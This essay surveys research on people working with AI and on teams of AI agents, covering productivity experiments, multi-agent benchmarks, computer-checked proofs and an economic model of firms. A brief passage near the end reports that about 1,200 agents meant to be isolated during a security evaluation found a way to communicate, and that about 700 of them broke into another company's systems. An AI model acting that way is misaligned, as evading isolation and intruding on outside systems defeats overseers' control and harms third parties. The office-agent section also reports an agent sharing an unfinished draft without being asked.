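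Vaccaro and colleagues also found more synergy where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments were not randomly assigned to divide the work, so tasks that divide easily may also happen to suit groups of people and AI. But the finding fits the doctor's difficulty, because she has fewer opportunities to overrule the system wrongly if they each have their own part to do.

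### A colleague or an AI

For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. They asked 791 employees to spend a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product or its packaging. They randomly assigned each employee to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

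| | Average quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

AI helped a person working alone at least as much as a colleague did. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI barely changed the average. Giving AI to a pair raised the pair's average by about 0.15, which could easily be chance.

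Pairs with AI seem more likely to produce outstanding proposals, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that combining AI with teamwork may be especially powerful for this. But a company could have the same two employees work separately, each with AI, and get two proposals instead of one, though it would then have to recognise the better one. If each proposal has an independent 7.7 per cent chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one does is 14.8 per cent, practically the same as the pair's 15 per cent.

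AI did seem to make people somewhat worse at recognising good ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for individuals and pairs using AI. A random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that AI tends to respond favourably to whatever its user proposes, where a colleague would object, and that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not fully work out themselves.

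In terms of the earlier model of choosing among ideas, AI raised the average quality of the ideas and made the judge less accurate. The first effect was larger here, since AI users still ended up with better ideas. But the experiment allowed only five ideas each. AI can produce hundreds, and poor judgement does more harm when there are more ideas to choose from.

AI also did some of the work that companies create mixed teams to do. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI, and the quality of the proposals did not suffer. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a laboratory experiment with 435 people in 122 teams.

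Procter & Gamble's experiment had no group in which AI worked alone. In many of the proposals, AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences, so it might have done nearly as well without anyone's help. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether there was any synergy between people and AI.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested what happens when an AI agent replaces a human teammate. They paired 2,234 people either with each other or with an agent built on GPT-4o, and gave each team 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate pictures, much as a human partner could. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

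People with an AI partner each made nearly six advertisements per session, 50 per cent more than people in human pairs, who made nearly eight between them. Replacing one person with the agent therefore cut a team's output by about a quarter and its human labour by half. Raters preferred the text from teams with AI and the pictures from human pairs. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they were displayed almost five million times, and those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

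People working with the agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people in human pairs and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Friendly conversation correlated with higher output in human pairs but with lower output and quality in teams with AI, where plain instructions correlated with better results. These correlations may not be causal, because Ju and Aral did not control how people talked.

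Teams with AI produced advertisements that were more alike. At Procter & Gamble, the gap between people's best and worst ideas was as wide with AI as without it, but ideas that differ in quality can still be similar in content. A company that wants one very good idea gains less from extra ideas when they overlap.

### An AI teammate in the office

These experiments lasted a day at most and gave everyone a clear task. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), by Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google and DeepMind, followed an AI agent in conditions closer to ordinary office life. The agent spent five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It had its own account, could read each team's chats and documents, and could file bug reports or schedule meetings on its own initiative. It produced more than 11,000 responses.

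The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams and did not measure productivity. The interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often it did or whether the agent was worth having. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, though a separate group chose the participants and analysed the interviews.

Opinions of the agent ranged from "lifesaver" to close to a nuisance. When a technical lead asked for a good design document, the agent found one that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the lead approved it. The agent also found a fault in a way that one user thought no human would have tried.

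Much of the trouble arose because the agent lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. It treated every file as current, so it quoted old notes as if they were policy and reported differences between successive drafts as contradictions. One morning, a team's developers had to stop work to deal with a batch of its comments that turned out to be false alarms. After informal discussions, it created documents that nobody opened. It tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports. When someone asked an employee how her poster was going, the agent posted a link to her unfinished draft.

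Boeing's engineers could rely on their shared model of the 777 because they knew that the model was the design. The teams in this study had plenty of records, but only their members knew which ones still mattered and who was supposed to see them. A new employee also lacks this knowledge at first, but usually hesitates, asks questions and starts with small tasks. One team gave the agent the same kind of start by confining it to low-stakes work in its own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct.

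The agent also changed how people dealt with each other. One participant said colleagues no longer answered some requests for help, because the agent had responded and they assumed somebody was handling the problem. Others disliked being watched, or moved sensitive conversations about hiring to chats the agent could not read. When that happens, fewer people hear what their colleagues are thinking, which is a loss for the organisation.

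Stricter privacy rules may solve one problem and create another. The developers stopped the agent from using information from private conversations in group chats. One user then felt that it lacked the discretion of a good project manager, who can act on something she has heard in private without repeating it.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who also worked on the Procter & Gamble experiment, reports similar trouble in his own team. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes the team's use of Claude Tag, a product Anthropic launched in June to bring its AI model into a team's Slack channels. Claude Tag took orders from everyone, started discussions and generated a lot of material, and nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator. Mollick thinks AI models understand individuals quite well but miss much of what happens between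 them, such as who gets to decide or how much people hate looking foolish in front of colleagues. When a model needs something, it tends to go back to whoever started the task, even if somebody else has the answer.

Better instructions would probably prevent some of these mistakes, as Mollick accepts. Greater intelligence alone may not prevent the rest, because even a brilliant stranger reading the same files would not know which draft was out of date.

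### Tiny teams and the companies around them

Mollick also hears from executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively, including a manufacturer, a bank and a software firm. They tell him that at almost every one, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year earlier, and quickly finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months. But productivity has not boomed across these companies, which have instead had political infighting and arguments about how to run a company where three people can do a department's work.

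The figures come from executives, and nobody explains how they measured productivity. Executives naturally talk about their most striking teams, and a project that finishes sooner isn't necessarily worth more. Still, one person with a good model can now do remarkable things. Mollick's example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model in November 2026.

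Even if the figures are right, a few tiny teams have a limited effect on a large company's total output. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees who each produce the same amount, and five teams of three become ten times more productive. The firm's output rises by 1.4 per cent. If they become a hundred times more productive, it rises by about 15 per cent. This explains part of the gap between the gains seen in teams and those seen in whole companies, and the gap would shrink if more people learned to work as those teams do.

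Surveys suggest that smaller gains are common. Loran (2026), a former Google executive, writes in a Fortune commentary that 80 per cent of employees feel more productive from AI, but only 37 per cent of companies see the benefit in their profits. The two percentages are hard to compare because one counts employees and the other companies. Employees may also be wrong about their own productivity, and profit is not a good measure of output. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass most of the saving on to customers, and profits will hardly move although every firm has become more productive.

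Neely (2026), in *Ten thousand AI accounts is not an AI strategy*, argues that competitors using the same few models are likely to manage cost cuts first, which their rivals can copy. He uses Mollick's distinction between automation, which means doing the same work more cheaply, and expansion, which means doing more and better work with the same people. One capable person can automate a task without anyone else changing how they work, but expansion needs new roles and processes.

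Another explanation is that the gains will come later. Microsoft points to the J-curve, a pattern the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has described in the adoption of new technology. Firms first spend time and money on retraining and reorganising, which lowers their measured performance before they see the benefits. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells AI to companies, so it benefits if people blame slow customers for disappointing results. People can also use the J-curve to excuse any lack of gains unless someone says in advance when the gains should arrive.

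### How companies lose the gains

AI can speed up a team's work far more than it speeds up the team's projects, because the steps AI doesn't do still take as long as before. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 60 go on work that AI can do and 40 on approvals, tests and waiting for customers. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the project still takes 40.6 days. The company therefore gets its projects done only about two and a half times as fast, even if the team is right that its own work goes a hundred times faster.

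That calculation assumes that the 40 days stay the same, but they may get longer, because faster teams send more work to the same reviewers. Suppose a legal department can check *c* documents a day and receives *a*. If documents arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory is

average days from arrival to approval = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

If the department can approve ten documents a day and eight arrive, each document takes half a day. If 9.5 arrive, each takes two days, so a 19 per cent rise in documents makes the delay four times as long. If 12 arrive, the department can't keep up, and the pile grows by two documents every day. The rest of the company then gets ten approved documents a day, however many the AI writes.

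*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes something similar. Twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using several AI tools. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. This was a small pilot, and the tight deadline may partly explain the result, but the AI users at Procter & Gamble also did worse at evaluation.

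A company could also have AI review the work, but copies of the model that wrote a document may miss the same errors. Reviewers under pressure might also approve documents they have barely read, which shortens the queue but leaves the mistakes for someone else to find. Or the company could ask whether it needs the documents at all. *Making AI Work*, an earlier post on Mollick's blog, notes that companies used to pay tens of thousands of dollars for one research report and can now generate hundreds for free. If they have no use for hundreds of reports, it is fair to question the purpose of the original one.

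Disputes about authority also cause delays. The fast teams in Mollick's account take on legal, marketing, engineering and sales work without much regard for the departments that used to do it. Those departments may object out of self-interest, but some also know things the team does not, such as what the company has already promised a customer. Until somebody decides which approvals the team still needs, each project can turn into a negotiation. People may also disagree about whose instructions a workplace agent should follow.

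Some companies have instead tried to remove the boundaries between departments. *Making AI Work* describes firms that move software engineers out of a central department and into small groups with marketing staff and subject experts. With AI, these groups can build in days what would have taken months of coordination. If these firms are typical, much of the gain comes from fewer handovers, and AI helps by letting a small group cover more kinds of work.

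Private use of AI also leads people to do the same work twice. Mollick remarks that a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI only has 10,000 private accounts. If 50 teams each built one of 30 obviously useful tools, chosen at random without consulting each other, they would build only 24 or 25 different ones on average, so about half of their effort would go into duplicates. Real teams have different needs, which should reduce the overlap, but AI's tendency to steer people towards similar ideas could increase it.

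What people learn from using AI can stay private as well. In the research sprint, individual sessions with the tools made it harder for teammates to understand what the others were doing. Psychologists call a team's shared knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory", and Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Learning to work together with AI*, values it as a form of organisational intelligence. Someone who asks an AI instead of a colleague may get a faster answer, but she doesn't find out what the colleague knows or let the colleague know what she is working on.

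Employees may also deliberately hide their methods. Downes, summarising an earlier article by Mollick, mentions people who have heard a frightening talk about the punishments for improper AI use. Someone who can do a day's work in an hour with AI may expect more work, or job cuts, if the boss finds out.

Even willing employees need time to turn their own AI shortcuts into tools that everyone can use. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) reports a two-year study by Katherine Kellogg and two colleagues of a medical centre and a law firm. Both organisations gave staff a secure place to experiment with AI, some training, and encouragement to build tools for general use. The medical centre now has 141 such tools and the law firm has three.

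At both the medical centre and the law firm, the experts who built the tools had to find out by trial and error what AI could do reliably, review its output with other departments, and adapt again when the models changed. The medical centre counted this work in performance reviews and promotions, provided technical help, and gave teams common standards for judging the results. The law firm's management saw little of this work, and more than 80 per cent of the experts there dropped out. Kellogg's team found no meaningful difference in the two organisations' technology or readiness for AI.

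With only two organisations to compare, we can't be sure that support made the difference. Legal research may be harder to get right than a patient-friendly discharge summary, although the researchers considered AI equally suitable for both. The number of tools is also a poor measure of how much time they save. But the law firm's experts behaved as you would expect busy people to behave when extra work brings them no reward, and the problem would probably arise in many other firms.

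### Four ways to bring AI into an organisation

Ethan and Lilach Mollick classify the alternatives to private accounts by whether AI takes part in the work or serves as shared infrastructure, and by whether the organisation keeps its current structure.

| | Keeps the present structure | Changes the structure |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takes part in the work** | AI as a teammate | Dark and twilight factories |
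| **AI is shared infrastructure** | Shared skills | Organisational operating system |

A company can use AI in several ways at once. An AI teammate, like the agent in the study by Qadri and colleagues, joins an existing team. Hoeijmakers uses the term "shared skills" for an arrangement in which people still work individually with AI but draw on a common stock of knowledge and methods. In a dark factory, AI agents carry out whole projects by themselves, while in a twilight factory people stay partly involved. An organisational operating system is AI that the whole organisation uses to coordinate its activities.

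Shared skills have the best evidence, since the medical centre's 141 tools are much the same thing. They reduce duplicated work and keep a method in use after its inventor leaves. They do little about review queues, and may lengthen them by making more people productive. Hoeijmakers expects better models to need less instruction in how to do a task and more information about the particular organisation. He has a stake in this because he builds such systems for companies, but his prediction fits what went wrong for the AI teammate.

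An organisational operating system could in principle deal with most of the losses at once. It could detect that two teams were building the same tool, or send a question to the person who knew the answer. It would need information on which documents were current, who had authority over what, and what each person was willing to share. The agent in the technology company lacked this information even in teams of ordinary size. A mistake by a system that coordinated everyone would also spread much further than a mistake by an agent in one team.

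Dark factories avoid many of these difficulties by leaving people out of the project. No colleague has to interpret the agent's emoji, and no work inside the project waits for a meeting. The tiny teams in the executives' stories may already be twilight factories, with two or three people directing many agents. People elsewhere in the company still have to review and sell the finished work, unless agents take over those jobs too. The agents also have to divide up a large project and fit the pieces together themselves, which people used to do.

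## Whether many AI agents can work as one organisation

In controlled tests, a team of AI agents usually does no better than a single agent with the same amount of computing, and on some tasks it does far worse. But in September and October 2026, two companies announced that dozens of agents had turned enormous mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, each in under a month. Most of the tests used small tasks, which leave little work to divide among agents. The proofs were much larger, mathematicians had already broken them into steps, and a program could reject any wrong step.

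### Where a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent works alone and the system simply joins their answers. In a centralised team, a manager agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a manager, but the workers can also message each other.

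The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task. The strongest of the nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to split that budget. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
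|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% (decentralised) |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | −19% | +2% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% (hybrid) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% (hybrid) |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent, but financial analysis suited them because the work could be divided and done in parallel. One agent could read the news about a company while others went through its official filings and its operations, and the manager then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and tended to run out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

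Planning in Minecraft is a serial task. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes a moment, and another to check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

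Each attempt had a small budget, averaging about 4,800 tokens of reasoning. A token is a word or part of a word, so four agents sharing that budget would have had perhaps two pages of text each. The results are good evidence that a team wastes effort on a small serial job, but weaker evidence about projects that would take one agent weeks.

Teams also rarely helped once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks in a set. This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94 per cent of software and computer administration cases. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 35 per cent of the time could nearly triple its score, while one at 63 per cent could raise it by at most 59 per cent. There were exceptions, such as decentralised teams that did slightly better on office tasks. The abstract of the journal version, *Capable language models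 can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

If the rule holds for newer models, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve. Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on newer models, but only for web research, where the ranking of the structures held up reasonably well. People also give better models harder tasks, and a single agent may still succeed at those less than half the time.

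### How large a team can get

The tests say little about large organisations, because the biggest teams had nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven. Decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The number of steps that a team of *n* agents took roughly followed

steps = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

so doubling a team from five to ten would triple the total number of steps. With a fixed budget, each step then has to be shorter. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too little left for their own reasoning once there are more than three or four of them. A firm can pay for a larger budget, though, and the formula describes small teams whose members mostly communicate freely, which no large firm allows.

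*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar limit in application development. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that, while total use kept rising. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the application, but both studies put the most efficient size at about that of a small human team.

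### How mistakes spread

A team can catch its members' mistakes or build on them. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams, where the manager checked the work. They estimated these figures from logs of what the agents did. The figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers.

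The difference in failure rates was far smaller. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks on average, centralised teams on 54 per cent and single agents on 53 per cent. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, the spread of errors did not significantly predict how well a team did.

A manager did reduce some kinds of mistake. Single agents forgot something they had already established in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the tasks, compared with about 8 per cent for centralised teams. But more communication channels gave agents more chances to misunderstand each other. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same job, rose from 1.8 per cent in centralised teams to 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

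In centralised teams doing web research, a strong model was more useful as a worker than as the manager. Among Anthropic's models, a weak manager with strong workers beat a team of only strong models, by 42 per cent to 32. That result did not hold for OpenAI's or Google's models, so it may reflect the particular models used more than management in general.

### One agent with the same computing

Researchers have often compared a team of agents with a single agent that gets one attempt. This comparison is unfair because the team calls the model more times. Five agents that exchange two rounds of answers call it ten times, and a single agent would also improve with ten attempts.

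Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how much this matters. In one of them, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among five agents, taken before they debated the question, was right 74.7 per cent of the time, but after the debate the agents were right 71.5 per cent of the time. The gain over a single attempt came from having five attempts, and the debate reduced it by about three points.

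Some comparisons in the nine studies tested teams against both one attempt and several attempts by a single model. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 they did no better than the several attempts. When the single model had repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The audit is not fully independent evidence, because the nine studies include the one by Kim and colleagues.

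Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how discussion can do harm. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the agents have the right answer. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Then

change in *p* = (1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

and discussion lowers accuracy whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, a group that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66, but a group that starts at 90 per cent falls to 84. The same conversation that helps weak agents makes strong ones worse, which may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found little benefit from teams when a single agent was already good. A better model might also be harder to talk out of a correct answer, however. If *b* were only 0.01, discussion would help any group that started below about 97 per cent.

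Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the comparison more tightly by giving a single agent and each of five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film, where that person was born and who founded the town. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

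With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.0. With only 100 tokens the debating team was well ahead, but that is too few for a model to reason properly. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. It tied more often than it won, but it also used fewer tokens.

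Their explanation comes from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a team passes on. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

because the agents write their messages from *C*. In other words, a summary can't contain more evidence about the answer than the file it summarises. Copies of an AI suffer this loss as much as human managers do.

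The argument depends on a single agent making full use of all the information it is given. Real models overlook things in long documents, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed team might then do better, with each member reading less. The argument also leaves out how much thinking a problem takes once an agent has the evidence. Anyone who knows the axioms of mathematics has all the evidence needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. When a problem needs an enormous amount of thinking, it may be worth losing some information to have many agents thinking at once.

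A team could also have an advantage if its members started with different information, as people in a firm do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by splitting the evidence for a four-option multiple-choice question among several agents. Even after debating, they did worse than random guessing. This was one experiment with one open-weight model, but it shows that agents can collectively have all the evidence they need and still fail to combine it.

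*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites 2026 work by the philosopher Toby Ord and another study as suggesting that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. The ratio probably depends on the model and the task. It also leaves out time, and saving time is often the reason for using a team. Ten agents can do ten pieces of work at once, while letting one agent reason ten times as long delays the result.

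*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, by the research group Epoch AI, also makes a technical argument for teams. An agent doing five unrelated subtasks in a row still has the first four in its working memory when it reaches the fifth. Five separate agents would each start with an empty working memory, which uses a computer's memory more efficiently. Epoch AI also notes that teams get better results by using more tokens, and that some customers may prefer a cheaper and slightly worse answer.

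### Why agents get in each other's way

In a 2025 study, Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Kim and colleagues, who adopted this classification, sort the failures into faulty specifications, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking. Imas and colleagues cite the study as finding that such systems fail on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks.

Those failure rates don't show how much poor teamwork is to blame unless they are compared with the rate for one agent on the same tasks. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent failed on more than half of the tasks. The systems that Cemri's team examined also ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models should make fewer mistakes of most kinds, so the list of failures is likely to stay accurate for longer than the failure rates.

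Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. The study's senior author, Diyi Yang, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than a lack of programming skill. Human programmers divide up responsibilities, report their progress and check each other's work, which she finds AI agents do not yet do reliably.

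Better models alone might not solve this. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* describes an experiment in which agents could help each other without losing anything and were explicitly instructed to do so. Across eight models, capability did not predict cooperation, and OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model for its time, did poorly. These agents had no conflict of interest, so the result casts doubt on the hope that copies with a common goal would easily work together. But companies have mostly trained models to work alone or with a human user, and they could train them to work with each other.

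Self-organising teams may waste their best members too. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, by Pappu, El and colleagues, studied agents that interacted freely instead of following fixed roles, and concluded that such teams hold back their experts. Majority voting wastes the cleverest people in a similar way.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, suggests that designers copy human organisations too closely. People build AI committees and give agents titles such as manager or reviewer, but an AI reviewer has no professional reputation to protect, and it has only the information in its instructions and the documents passed to it. Liu extends Coase's idea of transaction costs to handovers between agents, each of which requires extra work to transfer the context, check it and repair whatever the summary left out. A team is worth having only if the benefits of specialisation,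 parallel work, variety and checking outweigh this extra work.

Liu compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks, and ran real models on work such as software repair and legal review. Structures that imitated human ones often did worse when they added handovers that lost information. Agents did better with a shared record they could all inspect. The simulation results depend on the assumptions Liu built in, but the conclusion is plausible because Boeing's engineers used a shared model of the aircraft for the same purpose.

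### Two proofs that a computer could check

The most impressive teams of agents have worked on mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote the checked version in 24 days.

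Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, and their published proofs showed the agents which intermediate results they needed and roughly in what order. So people had done much of the work of dividing up the project, the step the Minecraft teams got wrong. The agents still had to be very capable, because a computer-checked proof can have no gaps and mathematicians leave out many steps they consider obvious. Axiom's project even exposed errors in the published proofs, though most were minor.

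A proof checker matters because small errors add up. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Without checking, the chance that the whole proof is right is about one in 23,000. With a checker, the agent learns which ten or so steps failed and tries them again.

The checker also handles much of the coordination. An agent can use a colleague's result after reading only its statement, without trusting the colleague or waiting for a reviewer, because the checker has already confirmed the proof. If two parts don't fit together, the checker rejects the combination at once, whereas Airbus discovered its wiring problem on the assembly line. In the earlier model of choosing among ideas, a proof checker is a perfect judge, so every extra attempt can be useful.

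A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a theorem as written, but not that the theorem and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend. An agent could write a subtly wrong version of a theorem and then give a valid proof of it. People can guard against this fairly easily by reading the theorem and its definitions, which takes far less time than reading the proof.

Credit can't be divided exactly between coordination, the ability of each agent and the checker, because their effects multiply. An agent with no chance of proving a difficult step will not prove it in a million attempts. If it has a one in a hundred chance on each attempt, a checker and about a hundred attempts will usually be enough, and other agents can make those attempts.

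We can still estimate how much time the teams saved. If Anthropic used 50 agents, they did 550 days of work between them, so one agent would have needed about a year and a half. On the same assumption, Axiom's project would have taken one agent a little over three years. These figures are probably too high, because a single agent would not have duplicated anyone's work, although it might have struggled to keep track of such a large project. Coordination cut the time from years to weeks, but the agents' ability and the checker made the proofs possible.

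A company could test this by repeating part of such a project with one agent and the same total computing, and then with many agents that could not see each other's results. It could also remove the checker and have the agents review each other's work. This last version would be closest to ordinary business, where no program can verify that a marketing plan is correct. Software is somewhere in between, since automatic tests catch many faults but not all.

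### What coordination added to a famous result

OpenAI used far more agents. About 10,000 of them worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and they solved it. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese news article about the project, reports that they ran for 88 hours and used about 130 billion tokens. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that this equals 4,000 years of one person's thinking. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 270 tokens a minute, so the comparison measures the amount of thinking, not its quality.

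Patel discussed the result with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, in the podcast episode *Noam Brown* (2026), released on 17 September. Brown said the success was mainly due to a general and very powerful model. He thought the use of many agents was eye-catching and might get too much credit, when it had contributed 10 per cent at most. Imas and colleagues report this figure as an estimate for recent frontier breakthroughs in general, but in 许's account Brown is talking about Navier–Stokes alone.

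Brown is well placed to judge, and he had no obvious reason to play down his own company's achievement. But his figure is an informed opinion, not an experimental result, and it can't refer to the time saved. Each agent used about 13 million tokens in 88 hours. At that speed, one agent would have needed a hundred years to use all 130 billion. Even if nine-tenths of the agents' work was wasted, one agent would still have needed ten years to do the rest. Brown's estimate makes more sense as a claim about what made the problem solvable.

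Ten thousand agents that never communicated would make 10,000 separate attempts, and the best might succeed. Coordination adds to this only if agents build on each other's work. Brown said that the agents did this to some extent, because they divided up the labour, checked one another and formed hierarchies without anyone designing these arrangements. They also repeated each other's work and lost information when they communicated, so 10,000 agents were much less than 10,000 times as fast as one.

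AI agents do not easily learn to coordinate. Imas and colleagues, whose model treats coordination and skill as separate abilities, report that, in OpenAI researchers' experience, agents trained together readily settle into working independently. This is safe for each agent because it avoids relying on others, but it leaves the team no more than a collection of individuals. OpenAI evidently expects to improve on this. InfoQ's *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* (2026) reports that the company began selling teams of agents as a product on 29 September, twelve days after the interview.

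Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well. Brown pointed out that progress in it depends almost entirely on thinking, the goal is clear, and the answer is easy to verify. AI research requires experiments, and a researcher often has to wait for one model to finish training before deciding what to try next. Most companies have similar waits, however many agents they use.

Agents have also coordinated without permission. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined in breaking into another company's systems. This shows that agents can organise themselves to pursue goals nobody gave them.

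## A model in which steady AI progress produces sudden change

AI agents have become very skilled but still work together badly. *Organizing Intelligence*, which Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in October 2026, presents a mathematical model of how firms and their staff are affected as AI improves at individual tasks and at coordination. In the model, firms produce more but don't necessarily grow when AI gets better at individual tasks, whereas better coordination can make them enormous. At a certain point, a small improvement in AI can also drive every firm that employs only people out of business, and this can happen long before any firm becomes enormous.

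### Competence and coordination

In the model, competence is how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. It covers everything that helps people or agents work together, such as clear messages, shared norms and a common aim. A coding test measures only competence. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* that tests of one AI working alone therefore miss much of what would change markets and wages.

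Let *L* be a firm's competence and *m* the number of its workers, counting people and AI copies alike. Let *c* be their average coordination, which has nothing to do with the *c* factor in research on small groups. The paper's main example uses this formula:

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*c* × 1/(1 + *m*)

The exponential term (e is about 2.72) represents the gains from dividing up the work, which come quickly in a small firm and then level off. The next term represents what each worker gains by building on colleagues' results. The last term represents the attention workers lose as they have more colleagues to keep up with. When *c* is below 1, lost attention eventually outweighs both kinds of gain.

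The best size for a firm is the one at which output per worker is highest. Adding a worker raises the logarithm of output per worker by about 1.75/(1 + *m*)² through the division of labour, and lowers it by about (1 − *c*)/(1 + *m*) by stretching everyone's attention. The two effects balance when

best size = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

| Average coordination | Best size | Output per worker at that size |
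|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × *L* |
| 0.90 | about 16 | 3.9 × *L* |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 × *L* |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × *L* |
| 1 | no finite best size | approaches 5.8 × *L* |
| Above 1 | no finite best size | grows without limit |

At a coordination of 0.75, a firm of 100 people would produce less per head than someone working alone. The best size roughly doubles each time the gap between *c* and 1 halves, so a steady rise in coordination makes firms grow faster and faster. As *c* rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the best size grows 29-fold, but output per worker only doubles.

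The formula for the best size does not include competence. If AI became ten times better at its tasks, an AI-only firm would be ten times as productive but would have no more reason to add workers. This fits Mollick's account of tiny teams whose gains do not spread to the rest of the company, largely because, he says, AI is "a single-player technology".

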